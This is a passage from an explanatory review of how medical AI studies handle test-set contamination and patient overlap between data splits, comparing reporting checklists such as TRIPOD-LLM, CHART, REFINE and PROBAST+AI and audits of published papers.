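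Researchers can also expose private test data by sending them to a model's developer. Suppose doctors paste 100 private reports into a commercial chatbot in January, correct its mistakes, and run the same reports through its successor in June. Depending on the terms of their account, the company may have trained the successor on both the reports and the corrections. The explanatory paper for CHART, a guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice, warns that companies can change a closed model or its training data at any time without users noticing (CHART Collaborative (2025), in *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies*). Running the model on the hospital's own computers keeps the reports and corrections from reaching the company this way.

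Information can also pass between test cases within one conversation. If a researcher enters a patient's March and September scans in the same chat, the model can use the first when it interprets the second. CHART therefore requires authors to report whether they entered prompts in separate chat sessions. Separate sessions may not be enough if the chatbot retains information across conversations.

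### Defences and their weak points

The simplest defence is to test on material that did not exist when the developer trained the model. Miao and colleagues advise against testing on public datasets unless researchers can demonstrate that the model has not trained on the specific task, or unless the data appeared after training. Many developers publish a cut-off date, the date of the newest material in the training data, which makes the second condition fairly easy to check. However, the date can be misleading:

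- Developers may continue to train a model after the cut-off for its pretraining data. CHART's explanatory paper gives an invented example of a study of GPT-4o, with a knowledge cut-off of 30 September 2023 and a version dated August 2024. Its correct answers come from a 2024 surgical guideline. The guideline is newer than the cut-off, but the company could have used it in later training.
- Many chatbots can search the web. In the same example, the researchers used the chatbot's web interface in April 2025. If its search function was on, it could have looked up the guideline, whatever its cut-off date.
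- New documents can contain old material. An exam published this year may reuse questions from earlier years.
- A date separates documents, not patients. As with any split by date, returning patients can be on both sides. This matters little for a chatbot that never saw the hospital's records, but a great deal for a model that the hospital trained itself.

Private data are a good defence against contamination from the web, as long as nobody has sent them to the developer, but other researchers cannot check them. The usual advice on open science is to publish the test set so that others can repeat the study, but a published test set may end up in the next model's training data. MI-CLAIM-GEN ranks complete sharing of code and data as the highest tier of transparency, while its accompanying text warns against testing on public data. A team could resolve this conflict by publishing the code and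 a synthetic version of the records, which the checklist also allows, and keeping the real test set private.

Researchers can also run a membership test, which tries to establish from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Miao and colleagues suggest checking whether the model can reproduce large portions of the dataset. If it can, contamination is almost certain, but a failure doesn't rule contamination out, because a model may remember that the answer to a question is C without being able to recite the question. They acknowledge this, and want authors who test on public data to list memorisation as a limitation even if the model fails to reproduce the data.

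Other membership tests look for subtler signs, such as text that the model predicts suspiciously well, and can both miss contaminated questions and flag clean ones. For example, a hypothetical test might flag 30% of the questions a model trained on and wrongly flag 5% of the others. In a set of 500 questions, 100 of which were in the training data, it would flag 30 of those 100 and 20 of the other 400. Deleting the 50 flagged questions would leave 70 contaminated questions among the remaining 450, reducing contamination only from 20% to about 16%.

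The test is more useful for estimating how much of a dataset is contaminated. If *p* is the share of questions flagged, *d* the share of contaminated questions that the test detects and *e* its false alarm rate, the contaminated share is

(*p* − *e*) / (*d* − *e*)

In the example, the estimate of contamination is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05), or 20%, which is correct. But researchers need to know the test's false alarm and detection rates. They can measure false alarms on text written after the model's training ended. To measure detection, they need text that was definitely in the training data, and the developer of a closed model won't usually provide a list. They could use very famous texts instead, but models memorise these more easily than obscure case reports, so the test would seem better at detection than it is and the estimate would be too low.

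Researchers can count overlap directly only if they have both sets of data, as Duong and colleagues did for brain tumour images. They cannot do this when a company keeps its training data secret.

### Wording of the four guidelines

Huo, Collins and colleagues, in *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications* (November 2025), sort reporting guidelines for language model studies by the purpose of the study. They recommend CHART for studies of models that summarise medical evidence or give health advice, and TRIPOD-LLM, the version of TRIPOD for language models, for most other uses, including developing a model, classifying or summarising records and predicting outcomes. GAMER covers the use of AI to write papers. The article does not discuss MI-CLAIM-GEN, and it appeared before REFINE, a checklist for language models and other large pretrained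 models, including those that interpret images. All four of its authors helped write CHART.

The table gives the wording on training data, dates and contamination. The numbers refer to checklist items, and MI-CLAIM-GEN does not number its items.

| Guideline | Training data | Dates | Test contamination | If the answer is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | 5a: sources "separately for the training, tuning, and/or evaluation datasets" | 5c: "the date of the oldest and newest item of text used"; 6a: "last date of training" | Only in the abstract checklist, 2i: "whether this information was held out during training/tuning where relevant" | 5a accepts "unknown"; authors cite the developer's information or state that it is not available |
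| CHART | 4c, only for new or altered models: "pre- and/or post-implementation/deployment data and parameters" | 3a: "date of release or last update" | No item | Authors report what they can and acknowledge the gap as a limitation |
| MI-CLAIM-GEN | "The origin of all data sources for model training, finetuning, or inference" | No item | "independence between training, validation (including for prompt engineering), and test sets" | Authors list potential leakage as a limitation |
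| REFINE | 1.3: how the developer or authors pretrained and adapted the model | 1.1: "training/knowledge cutoff date"; 4.4: "publication date" of the test data | 4.10: "Separation of training, fine-tuning, internal testing, and external testing datasets" | Under 4.4, authors state the proprietary restrictions and their source |

Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) explain in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* that cut-off dates help readers judge the potential for leakage or contamination. But no item in the main checklist requires authors to state whether the model could have trained on the test data. The nearest request is in the separate checklist for abstracts, although abstracts usually have looser requirements.

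TRIPOD-LLM's glossary defines leakage as the use of test data in training or fine-tuning. Read strictly, this definition does not cover patient overlap, because a patient's earlier notes can be used in training without being test data if only the later notes are in the test set. However, Item 16d requires studies that evaluate a model on patient data to report the number of participants in each analysis. As with TRIPOD+AI, readers can add up these numbers to look for overlap among the study's own partitions.

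The dates in item 5c are also a rough guide to contamination, because they refer to when a text was written. A private hospital note from 2015 could look contaminated even if it has never been online. A better guide is the date on which a dataset became public. In *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) tell authors to give this date, and warn that a dataset released before the model's pretraining cut-off may be contaminated. They also tell authors to report their own or their institution's earlier uses of the dataset, which would expose the January and June problem described above.

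REFINE has 44 items, ten of them on "dataset integrity". Its 57 developers included Charles Kahn, Linda Moy, Ali Tejani and Michail Klontzas, who had worked on CLAIM, and it comes closest to CLAIM in covering how authors separate their data. The instructions for item 4.10 require authors to explain how they ensured independence, "e.g., separation by patient ID, study date, or site". Study date is the weakest of these examples because returning patients can have studies on both sides of the split. Authors must also confirm that they used no test data in training, fine-tuning or optimising prompts.

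Item 4.10 is difficult to complete for a commercial model because REFINE counts pretraining as training, and authors who don't know what data the company used cannot honestly give the confirmation. The form lets them answer "Partial", but the instructions for item 4.10, unlike those for 4.4, do not explain what to write if the answer is unknown. A weakness of item 4.4 is that authors using popular public datasets need only acknowledge in general terms that others have used them before, although these are the datasets a model is most likely to have seen.

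MI-CLAIM-GEN is the only one of the four to mention patient-level splitting in the checklist itself, where the entry on independence includes the words "and data is split at the patient level". This improves on the 2020 checklist, which did not mention patients. However, authors now need only to have "described" the independence of their sets, whereas the 2020 wording was "proven". These quotations come from the preprint. A journal version was later published as *The MI-CLAIM-GEN checklist for generative artificial intelligence in health*.

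CHART is the weakest of the four on this subject. None of the 39 checklist subitems in CHART Collaborative (2025), *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, requires a training cut-off or a statement on contamination. The invented example in the explanatory paper includes a cut-off date, so the group evidently saw some value in it, but authors who use only the checklist will not know to give one. The statement does encourage authors to share training data, mainly so that readers can look for bias and copyrighted material. Huo and colleagues direct studies of ready-made chatbots that give health advice to CHART, so it asks the least about training data from the authors who are least likely to know about it.

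### Prompts as a form of tuning

Researchers who do no training of their own usually still adjust something, such as the prompt. If they try ten wordings on the test cases and report the score of the best one, they have used the test set for tuning.

Miao and colleagues recommend setting aside separate cases for developing prompts, and note that earlier studies used 5% of the data or at least 50 to 100 samples. All of a patient's records should be on one side of this split too. Worked examples in the prompt should also come from patients outside the test set, and Miao and colleagues count learning from these examples as training.

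Item 9b of TRIPOD-LLM requires authors to report which data they used to develop their prompts, and item 2.1 of REFINE covers how they partitioned those data. CHART requires them to describe where their prompts came from and how they evolved, but not whether the cases they used while developing them also appeared in the test set. In CHART's invented example, the researchers revise their prompts after seeing the model's output and then report 58 correct answers on 60 patient cases. A reader can't tell whether they used any of those 60 cases to revise the prompts.

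### What authors can report when developers withhold the training data

No checklist can make a company reveal its pretraining data, and a guideline that demanded the information could push researchers to guess or to leave the item blank. TRIPOD-LLM lists "unknown" among its example answers on data sources, and CHART and REFINE let authors explain that the information is unavailable. The CHART group adds that researchers should move towards open models. That would help only if developers also released their training data, since a company can publish a model's weights without revealing what it was trained on.

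Allowing "unknown" is reasonable, but the word alone gives readers little information. Every study of the same commercial model can include it, whether the researchers tested the model on last month's hospital records or on exam questions that have been online for a decade. Miao and colleagues answer the objection better by putting the burden on the choice of test data. Authors know whether their test set is public, when it became public, whether they have used it before and whether they sent it to an outside company, and they can report all of this without the developer's help.

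Authors also often omit details they could easily find. All 246 radiology papers that Suh and colleagues reviewed named the model, but only 68 (27.6%) gave the exact version, and 88 (35.8%) gave the date when they used it. Without the version, readers can't look up the cut-off date even if the company publishes it. The exact version appeared in 26.6% of papers before TRIPOD-LLM was first published online in July 2024 and in 28.7% in the five months after, but that period is too short to judge the guideline's effect. A systematic review of language models in kidney medicine, *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, applied TRIPOD-LLM to its studies and found that their data descriptions were often incomplete.

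For the team in the first example, which fine-tuned a model on 800 patients and tested it on 200, an honest account could take three sentences:

> No patient was in both the fine-tuning and test sets. The model's developer does not disclose the pretraining data, so we cannot rule out that they include the test patients' records. The hospital has never published these records or sent them to an outside company.

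## What reviewers find when they check the split

Systematic reviewers have to judge a data split from the paper's description of it. For prediction models, they usually use PROBAST, launched in 2019, or PROBAST+AI, which replaced it in March 2025. Only the newer tool has a question about data leakage, so a "low risk of bias" rating in an older review does not mean that the reviewers considered patient overlap.

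### From optimism to leakage

Wolff, Moons and colleagues introduced the original tool in *PROBAST* after seven rounds of consultation with 40 experts. Reviewers answer 20 questions in four domains: participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. None of the questions mentions leakage, training sets or test sets. The closest is question 4.8, on whether developers accounted for "overfitting, underfitting and optimism in model performance". Optimism is how much better a model performs on the data it learned from than on new data. A team that held back 20% of its images and reported the score on those would seem to have dealt with optimism, so a reviewer could answer "yes" in good faith even if every test patient also had images in the training set.

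Wolff and colleagues called random splits an inefficient form of internal validation, because the two parts differ only by chance and the model has less data to learn from. This objection would apply equally to a split that kept each patient's data in one part.

PROBAST+AI has two new questions that bear on the split, both in the part on evaluating a model. Question 4.5 applies if developers split their data into training and test sets, and reads "was there evidence that data leakage was avoided?" Question 4.6 applies if they used resampling, such as cross-validation or bootstrapping, and covers whether they repeated every step of model development in each round. The team that picks its predictors from the whole dataset before cross-validating, as Rosenblatt and colleagues did deliberately in their experiment, would fail 4.6. (The part on developing a model has its own question 4.5, on overfitting,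 so a review that cites "4.5" needs to specify the part.)

The word "evidence" in 4.5 is helpful because it means a reviewer who merely sees no sign of leakage should not answer "yes". But neither question mentions patients, so reviewers have to turn to the glossary. There, Moons and colleagues define leakage as development data inadvertently ending up in the evaluation. Under a separate entry, they add that evaluation data should "ideally" come from different participants, and refer the reader back to the entry on leakage.

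A reviewer who reads the glossary literally might skip question 4.5 for a study that uses cross-validation and answer only 4.6, because the glossary lists splitting, resampling and cross-validation as separate techniques. If the researchers shuffled their images into five folds and repeated every step in each round, the answer to 4.6 is "yes", even though each patient's images were scattered over several folds. It makes more sense to treat each round of cross-validation as a split and answer both questions.

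The other is the external test on a dataset that has hidden patient overlap with the training data. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PROBAST+AI: an interpretation of the tool*, a Chinese guide for reviewers, apply question 4.5 only to internal testing. They did not help to develop the tool, and they acknowledge that parts of their reading are subjective. A reviewer who followed them would mark 4.5 "not applicable" for a team that trained on the Figshare brain tumour images and tested on SARTAJ, which contains many of the same slices. The reviewer might still catch the problem under question 4.1, but only if they knew about the overlap. That question covers whether the evaluation went beyond apparent performance (the score on the development data), and Zou and colleagues answer "no" if the development and evaluation data partly coincide.

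### How an answer becomes a rating

Reviewers answer each question "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and can answer "not applicable" to some. "Yes" always points towards low risk. Moons and colleagues reserve "no information" for papers that report too little for reviewers to judge.

The reviewer then uses the answers to rate each domain as low, high or unclear risk. Moons and colleagues leave room for discretion, so a single "no" does not automatically make a domain high risk. Zou and colleagues are stricter. They rate a domain low if every answer is "yes" or "probably yes", and high if any answer is "no" or "probably no", unless there is a special reason for leniency. If one answer is "no information" and the rest are favourable, they rate the domain unclear. They combine the four domains in the same way, so one unclear domain makes the whole evaluation unclear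 if the others are low.

The table shows how the stricter rule applies to the example sentence, "Images were randomly divided into training (80%) and test (20%) sets", and to variations on it, assuming that every other answer in the analysis domain is favourable.

| What the paper reports | Likely answer to 4.5 | Analysis domain |
|---|---|---|
| The specimen sentence only | No information | Unclear |
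| The sentence, and totals of 4,000 images and 1,000 patients | Probably no | High |
| The sentence, and that each patient supplied one image | Probably yes | Low |
| The sentence, and "All images from one patient went to the same set" | Yes or probably yes | Low |
| That images of one patient could go to different sets | No | High |

Reviewers could reasonably disagree about the second row. If the team shuffled the images, about 590 of the 1,000 patients would have images in both sets, but the paper does not quite establish that the team did so, and a cautious reviewer might prefer "no information". In the fourth row, the choice between "yes" and "probably yes" depends on whether the paper also rules out other leakage, such as processing all the images together before the split.

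The first and fourth rows show how poor reporting leads to a poor rating. Two teams may split their data by patient in the same way, but if only one paper includes the ten-word sentence saying so, it is rated "low" and the other "unclear". This is fair to readers, who can't tell that the second team was careful, though it must be frustrating for the team.

The first and last rows are harder to defend, because a team that reports an image-level split gets "high" while a team that used one without reporting it gets "unclear". This gives authors who know how the tool works a small incentive to be vague.

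Reviewers can remove most of this incentive by answering "probably no" when a dataset has several images per patient and the paper does not mention the level of the split. The guide by Zou and colleagues sets a precedent. If a reviewer cannot tell whether researchers dropped patients with missing data, the guide recommends "no" or "probably no" over "no information", because most modelling methods drop such patients automatically. Ordinary data-splitting software likewise shuffles rows or files unless the user tells it which ones belong together. Some careful teams would get an undeserved "high", so it would be decent to email the authors first.

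Whether patient overlap is acceptable also depends on the model's intended use, which reviewers specify in the first step of PROBAST+AI. If the model is meant to follow known patients over time, reviewers could accept later records from the training patients as a test set.

### Why the overall rating reveals little about the split

In their guide, Zou and colleagues work through an example, a model that predicts severe sepsis up to 48 hours ahead, developed on records from 461 American hospitals. They answer "yes" to 4.5 because the training and test data did not overlap. They do not explain whether this means that no patient was in both sets or only that no record was, which matters for hospital data because people with serious illnesses often return. They mark 4.6 "not applicable" on the grounds that the study used no resampling, but a few lines earlier they report that it used ten-fold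 cross-validation, which they count as resampling in their explanation of 4.6. Busy reviewers are likely to make similar mistakes on these two questions.

None of this affected the sepsis model's rating. The original researchers had not reported calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match the observed frequency of events. That omission alone was enough to rate the analysis domain, and therefore the whole evaluation, as high risk.

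This is typical, since most published models fail for reasons unrelated to the split. Reviewers who used the 2019 tool on 152 studies of machine learning models rated 148 of 171 analyses (87%) at high risk of bias. Of the 152 models, 85 had too few outcome events for the number of predictors, and 62 were developed with inadequate handling of missing data. If the tool had included a question on leakage, a bad answer could have changed the overall rating of at most 23 analyses, because the other 148 were already rated at high risk.

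The risk-of-bias ratings are somewhat informative. Researchers who rated a registry of 556 clinical prediction models found 95% at high risk of bias. When other teams tested the models on new patients, discrimination (the ability to rank patients by risk) fell by a median of 11.7% for models at high risk of bias and 0.9% for those at low risk. Leakage may explain some of that difference, but so may small samples and badly chosen predictors, and the overall rating does not separate these causes.

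The usual way of presenting results makes this worse. Wolff and colleagues suggested a table with a plus, minus or question mark for each study in each domain. Under their version of the tool, a minus for analysis could come from any of nine questions, so reviewers who want to inform readers about data splits have to publish the answers to the individual questions. *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, a review of cancer models, does so. For the question on whether developers used an appropriate data source, its table gives 115 favourable answers, 19 unfavourable and 18 "no information" for the 152 models at the development stage. About one model in eight therefore came from a paper with too little information to judge even whether the data source was appropriate.

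One improvement in PROBAST+AI is that reviewers rate each kind of performance separately. A paper can be rated at high risk of bias for an internal test with an image-level split and at low risk for a sound external test, so readers know which accuracy figure to use.

Its exception for evaluations without any external test needs care, however. Such an evaluation might normally rate as high risk, but Moons and colleagues allow reviewers to change this to low if the developers used a large dataset and some form of internal validation, and the other domains are sound. The exception is reasonable when the dataset includes many patients. The malaria collection described earlier has 27,558 images, but they come from about 200 people. A reviewer who counted images and accepted a split by cell as internal validation would lower the risk rating of the studies that most need a warning.

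### Diagnostic accuracy and the unfinished QUADAS-AI

Reviewers of diagnostic tests usually use a different family of tools, QUADAS. QUADAS-2, the version used for most of the past fifteen years, dates from 2011 and has domains for patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. Like the 2015 STARD list, it suits tests that do not learn from patient data. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* used QUADAS-2 but warned that it may miss biases specific to AI, including leakage. A reader who saw only the ratings might assume the reviewers had checked for leakage.

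*Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI* (Guni, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan for QUADAS-AI, an AI version of QUADAS-2. The team's preparatory study had found that only just over half of systematic reviews of AI diagnostic accuracy used QUADAS-2. They expected to survey more than 150 experts worldwide and finish by the end of 2024. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies*, a later scoping review, still lists the tool as in development, and no finished version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

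Reviewers who cite QUADAS-AI have not all used the same list of questions. *Detection and Management of Geographic Atrophy Secondary to Age-Related Macular Degeneration* explains that QUADAS-AI had no complete set of items yet, so it uses its own list of nine questions in four domains, compiled from the QUADAS-AI group's published examples and other literature. *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection* describes QUADAS-AI as a consensus-based tool with four domains. *Deep learning for early diagnosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models that detect an eye cancer, lists five, one of which covers how developers trained the model and tested it internally. A "low risk" rating under QUADAS-AI therefore depends on which list the reviewers used, and a reader who cares about patient overlap has to find that list in a supplement.

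QUADAS-3, the new version of the general tool, came out in February 2026. Its four domains for bias are participants, index test, target condition and analysis, so it has no separate domain for training data. But in the second of the six phases described by the University of Bristol, reviewers define an ideal test accuracy trial for each question in their review. For an AI system, that trial would surely recruit only people whose data the developers had never used. If reviewers write this down at the start, an image-level split plainly fails their standard. Reviewers also judge each accuracy estimate separately, as in PROBAST+AI. Guni and colleagues had planned to adopt the structure of QUADAS-3 if a draft became available in time, so the AI version may yet build on it.

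### Audits based on published methods

Ratings of whole studies cannot show how often patients overlap between splits, so researchers have had to check the splits. Most have done so by reading methods sections.

In a 2017 paper, Saeb and colleagues reviewed studies that used wearable sensors or smartphones to predict clinical outcomes, and found that almost half had split their data by record. Some participants in those studies almost certainly appear in both the training and test sets, although nobody has compared the lists of participants.

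Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, found the same pattern in studies that used neural networks to detect disorders from EEG (brain-wave) recordings. Researchers in this field cut each recording into short segments, and most of the studies assigned segments to training and test sets without keeping each person's segments together. The 2026 survey of EEG methods described earlier still reported sharp drops in accuracy when models were tested on new people.

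In *Convolutional neural networks for classification of Alzheimer's disease*, the most cited audit of brain-scan studies in dementia, Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2020) concluded that more than half of the papers they surveyed may have suffered from data leakage. This figure includes papers in which they could not rule leakage out. It also covers faults other than splitting by image, such as augmenting the data before the split or having no independent test set. The share with proven patient overlap must be smaller, but it is not clear from the headline figure by how much.

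The dental review by Hashim and colleagues is more recent but small. In it, four of 16 publications confirmed a patient-level split. If the 16 were a random sample of a larger literature, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%.

The rebuilt pathology models discussed earlier give no estimate of patient overlap, because none of the original papers described the split in enough detail.

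*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed papers on covid-19 models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. Of 2,212 papers, 415 passed an initial screening and only 62 passed a quality check, which for deep learning relied on items from CLAIM. The team judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Many papers therefore dropped out for incomplete reporting, before anyone could assess whether their methods were sound.

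Roberts and colleagues also warned about "Frankenstein" datasets, which are assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. Researchers who combine two of these may train and test on the same patients without knowing it. The practice seems to have continued, since the merged brain tumour collections that Duong and colleagues analysed in 2026 have this fault.

The widest survey is Kapoor and Narayanan's, published in 2023. They compiled it from earlier reviews in which specialists looked for errors in their own fields. It lists hundreds of affected papers in 17 fields, but this count of known cases can't be turned into a rate because it leaves out fields that nobody has checked. The count also covers eight types of leakage, and patient overlap is only one of them. The survey's main consequence was the REFORMS checklist. No one appears to have repeated the survey to find out whether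 the share of affected papers has fallen.

### Audits based on the data

A few researchers have checked the data themselves, as Duong and colleagues did for brain tumours and Tampu and colleagues did for the Kermany retinal collection. Their results are much more reliable than anything reported in a methods section, but they apply to datasets, and the number of papers affected depends on how many teams used the split as supplied.

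One faulty split can also undermine many papers, including those that report it correctly. A team that downloads a dataset with a ready-made test set may write that it "used the official split", and a reviewer may take this as a sign of good practice. CLAIM's advice to use established splits encourages both the team and the reviewer. To answer question 4.5 properly, a reviewer has to look up how the dataset's creators made the split. For the Stanford radiology reports, that information was on a public discussion page.

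Data audits are also limited, because they are possible only where the images are public and someone can recover the patients' identities. Public collections with many images per patient are probably more prone to overlap than a hospital's own well-kept records, so the very high figures from brain tumour datasets should not be extended to private data.

### Unreported splits and proven overlap

The audits measure both the share of papers that don't report the level of the split and the share in which patients actually overlap. The first is much easier to count, but it isn't a substitute for the second.

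A paper can omit the level of its data split and still have no patient overlap. Each patient may have supplied only one image, or the team may have split by patient and either thought it too obvious to mention or cut the sentence to meet a word limit. A paper can also report a patient-level split and be wrong. A patient may have had different identifiers at two hospitals, or the team may have relied on an inaccurate dataset description.

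Reviewers can still put limits on the answer. Suppose a review covers *N* papers, of which *s* credibly report that no patient is in two partitions, *o* have demonstrated overlap, and *u* are unclear. The share with overlap then lies between

*o* / *N* and (*o* + *u*) / *N*

In a hypothetical review of 100 papers, 30 keep patients separate, 20 have overlap and 50 are unclear. Overlap therefore affects between 20% and 70% of the papers. A reviewer who drops the unclear papers gets 20 out of 50, or 40%, but this assumes that overlap is as common in the unclear papers as in the others, which may be wrong. If most of the unclear papers omit this detail because they had one image per patient, perhaps a tenth of them have overlap and the true figure is 25%. If most omit it because the authors never thought about patients, the share might be 70% and the true figure 55%.

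The same calculation for the dental review gives a range of 0% to 75%, if the four confirmations are correct and none of the other 12 papers contains proof of overlap. The range is wide because little is known about overlap in that literature. It would be wider if some of the confirmations were mistaken.

The stricter use of PROBAST+AI suggested above, answering "probably no" when a paper is silent, makes sense for deciding how far to trust the paper's results. It would be misleading in an estimate of how common overlap is, because the 50 unclear papers in the example could all become unfavourable answers and readers might conclude that 70% of the studies had leakage. The cancer review's table combines "no" and "probably no" in one column, as many reviews do. For question 4.5, it would be better to report them separately and give the reason for each "probably no". It would also be better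 to separate and explain "not applicable" answers, which reviewers often enter for CLAIM's item on disjoint partitions and which can hide the fact that nobody tried to answer the question.

Reviewers can resolve some of the unclear papers with modest effort. They can check whether the patient counts add up, look for identifiers in a public dataset's file names, and run any released code to see what it shuffles. They can also ask the authors whether they split by image or by patient, and how they know. Each paper that moves from *u* to *s* or *o* narrows the range by 1/*N*, so settling 30 of the 50 unclear papers in the hypothetical review would narrow it from 50 percentage points to 20.

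## Journal requirements and their effect on what studies report

Editors can return a manuscript and ask the authors about the data split, so they can often resolve doubts that systematic reviewers can't. But in 2023 few imaging journals named an AI reporting guideline in their instructions to authors. Randomised experiments, all from outside AI, suggest that requiring authors to complete a form does little by itself to change what studies report.

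### What journals ask authors to submit

An author submitting a prediction model to BMJ can fully complete the required TRIPOD+AI checklist without stating whether the data were split by patient or at another level, because the checklist has no item for this.

CLAIM is a better form for imaging journals, but two surveys found that they seldom asked for it. *Meta-research on reporting guidelines for artificial intelligence* (Koçak, Keleş and Köse, 2024) covered the instructions of 98 journals, and *The endorsement of general and artificial intelligence reporting guidelines in radiological journals* (Zhong, Xing and colleagues, 2023) covered those of 117.

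| | Koçak, Keleş and Köse | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the instructions | September 2023 | July 2023 |
| Journals | 98, from the top half of the field by impact factor | 117, at all levels of impact factor |
| Named an AI-specific guideline | 5 | 2 |
| Required a completed AI checklist | 3 | 0 |
| Named TRIPOD (2015) | 26 | 25 |
| Required a completed TRIPOD checklist | 1 | 2 |

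The surveys covered different sets of journals, which probably explains most of the disagreement about AI checklists. Of the five journals in the first survey, three named CLAIM and two named narrower checklists, one for heart imaging and one for medical physics.

In the first survey, 75 of the 98 journals named at least one guideline unrelated to modelling, such as CONSORT for randomised trials, and 36 of those required a completed checklist, so editors did not object to checklists in general. AI guidelines were newer, and journals usually let researchers submit AI studies without a checklist.

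Checks by reviewers were even rarer. Only 16 of the 98 journals published instructions for reviewers, and only *European Radiology* mentioned an AI guideline in them. It mainly asked reviewers to check that authors had supplied a CLAIM checklist, which is much easier than checking whether the answers are right.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which publishes *Radiology* and *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, promotes CLAIM to authors on its page *AI Publications*, but this does not oblige them to submit the checklist. Journals that publish a guideline do not necessarily require it either. *BMJ*, *Nature Medicine* and *The Lancet Digital Health* all published CONSORT-AI in 2020.

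Requirements are also uncommon in general medicine. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only about 20% of top medical journals mentioned TRIPOD in their instructions. Of the 53 covid-19 studies the paper examined, four appeared in journals that recommended TRIPOD, while 44 appeared in journals with a data-sharing policy, and 21 of those policies also covered code. A code policy may do more to expose a bad split than a reporting guideline, since anyone who reads the code can check whether it splits the data by image or by patient.

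Both surveys of imaging journals predate TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and the 2024 version of CLAIM. More journals have probably added AI guidelines to their instructions since then, so the figures are better read as a baseline than as a description of late 2026.

### The umbrella review of CLAIM

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak, Köse and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what imaging papers report. It is an umbrella review, meaning a review of other reviews, and covers 35 reviews that had scored papers against the 2020 version of the checklist. Fifteen of these gave a completed checklist for every paper, which allowed analysis of each item across 421 papers published between 1997 and 2024. The scores came from the reviewers, not the papers' authors.

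The median paper reported 26 of the 42 items. Median compliance, the share of applicable items that a paper reported, was 68%, and the middle half of papers fell between 59% and 75%. About one paper in ten reported fewer than half of its applicable items. Mean compliance was 63% in a wider set of 18 reviews covering 993 papers.

Compliance was higher in papers published after CLAIM than in earlier ones (P = 0.004), but the raw number of reported items was not significantly higher (P = 0.15). Compliance also did not rise from year to year after 2020. Its correlation with publication year was −0.06 (P = 0.37), whereas a positive correlation would be expected if authors were gradually learning to use the checklist.

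The difference between the two measures comes from items that reviewers judge not to apply. If a paper reports *R* items and *N* items do not apply to it, its score is *R* and its compliance is

*R* / (42 − *N*)

A paper that reports 26 of 42 items has a compliance of 62% if every item applies. If four items do not apply, the figure is 26/38, or 68%, and if eight do not, it is 26/34, or 76%. Compliance can therefore rise even if papers report no more items. A clear rise in compliance with little change in the score would be expected if reviewers excused more items in later papers, though better reporting may account for some of the rise.

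#### The item on the level of the split

Item 21 of the 2020 checklist covers the level at which partitions are disjoint. Reviewers marked it "not applicable" in at least half of the papers, as they did for only two other items. Those two, on selecting subsets of the data and combining several models, include the words "if applicable". Item 21 does not, and any study that divides its data does so at some level.

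"Not applicable" is correct for a team that only tested a finished model on outside data. It is debatable for a team with one image per patient, which could have answered "patient". These two cases seem unlikely to make up half of the imaging literature, so some reviewers probably marked "not applicable" for papers where the item did apply.

Marking item 21 "not applicable" freely makes reporting of the split look better than it is. The item is not among the 11 that the review lists as omitted by at least half of the applicable papers. But if reviewers marked it not applicable for at least half of the 421 papers, at most 210 stated the level. For example, if reviewers excused 60 of 100 papers and found the level in 30 of the other 40, compliance would be 75%, although only 30% of the papers gave the information.

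One group of reviewers may have strongly influenced this result. Of the 421 papers, 222 came from a single review of models that identify brain tumours on MRI. If those reviewers routinely marked item 21 as not applicable, these papers alone would account for more than half of the total. That would be unfortunate, because Duong and colleagues found so much patient overlap in brain tumour imaging. The umbrella review's dataset is public, so anyone could check.

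In the review, later papers were more likely to report the level of the split, with a correlation of 0.345 over the whole period. Reporting increased more for only one of the other 41 items, a diagram of how participants were selected. Among papers published after CLAIM, however, the correlation was 0.116 and not statistically significant (P = 0.09).

That weaker result is still compatible with a modest improvement after 2020. The published figures fit a sample of about 213 papers from that period, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.25. The same sample size fits the figures for overall compliance, which suggests that the calculation for item 21 included papers marked "not applicable". If so, part of the trend could come from changes in how reviewers used that mark.

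#### Other reasons for caution

The way papers were selected may also have favoured the later ones. Thirty-seven of the 421 came from the covid-19 review by Roberts and colleagues, who used CLAIM items to decide which deep learning papers were good enough to examine. If these 37 are the papers that passed, as seems likely, they were in the sample partly because they complied with CLAIM. They would make up about one in six of the papers published after the checklist.

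Reviewers' judgements vary as well. More than one person scored the papers in 28 of 33 reviews, but only three of those 28 measured how well the scorers agreed. The most common complaints about CLAIM were that some items do not suit every study and that deciding whether a paper reports an item is subjective. The 2024 form addresses the first complaint by giving authors a "Not Applicable" option, but authors can now misuse it, as reviewers apparently did.

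Papers in journals with high impact factors complied better. *Radiology* had the highest median compliance of the ten journals with the most papers, though it contributed only nine papers. The commentary *Quality of reporting of studies on artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) takes the link with impact factor as a sign that journals enforce reporting standards unevenly. That may be right, but stronger teams also tend to submit to those journals and might report more wherever they publish.

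Compliance scores also give every item the same weight. In a study to which all 42 items apply, reporting the level of the split is worth 2.4 percentage points, the same as reporting the source of funding, so a paper can score well without telling readers how patients were divided. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (2026), a review of models that detect disease around dental implants, found a mean compliance of 73%. None of the studies it reviewed gave a table of patient characteristics for each partition, which would let readers add up the patients and look for overlap.

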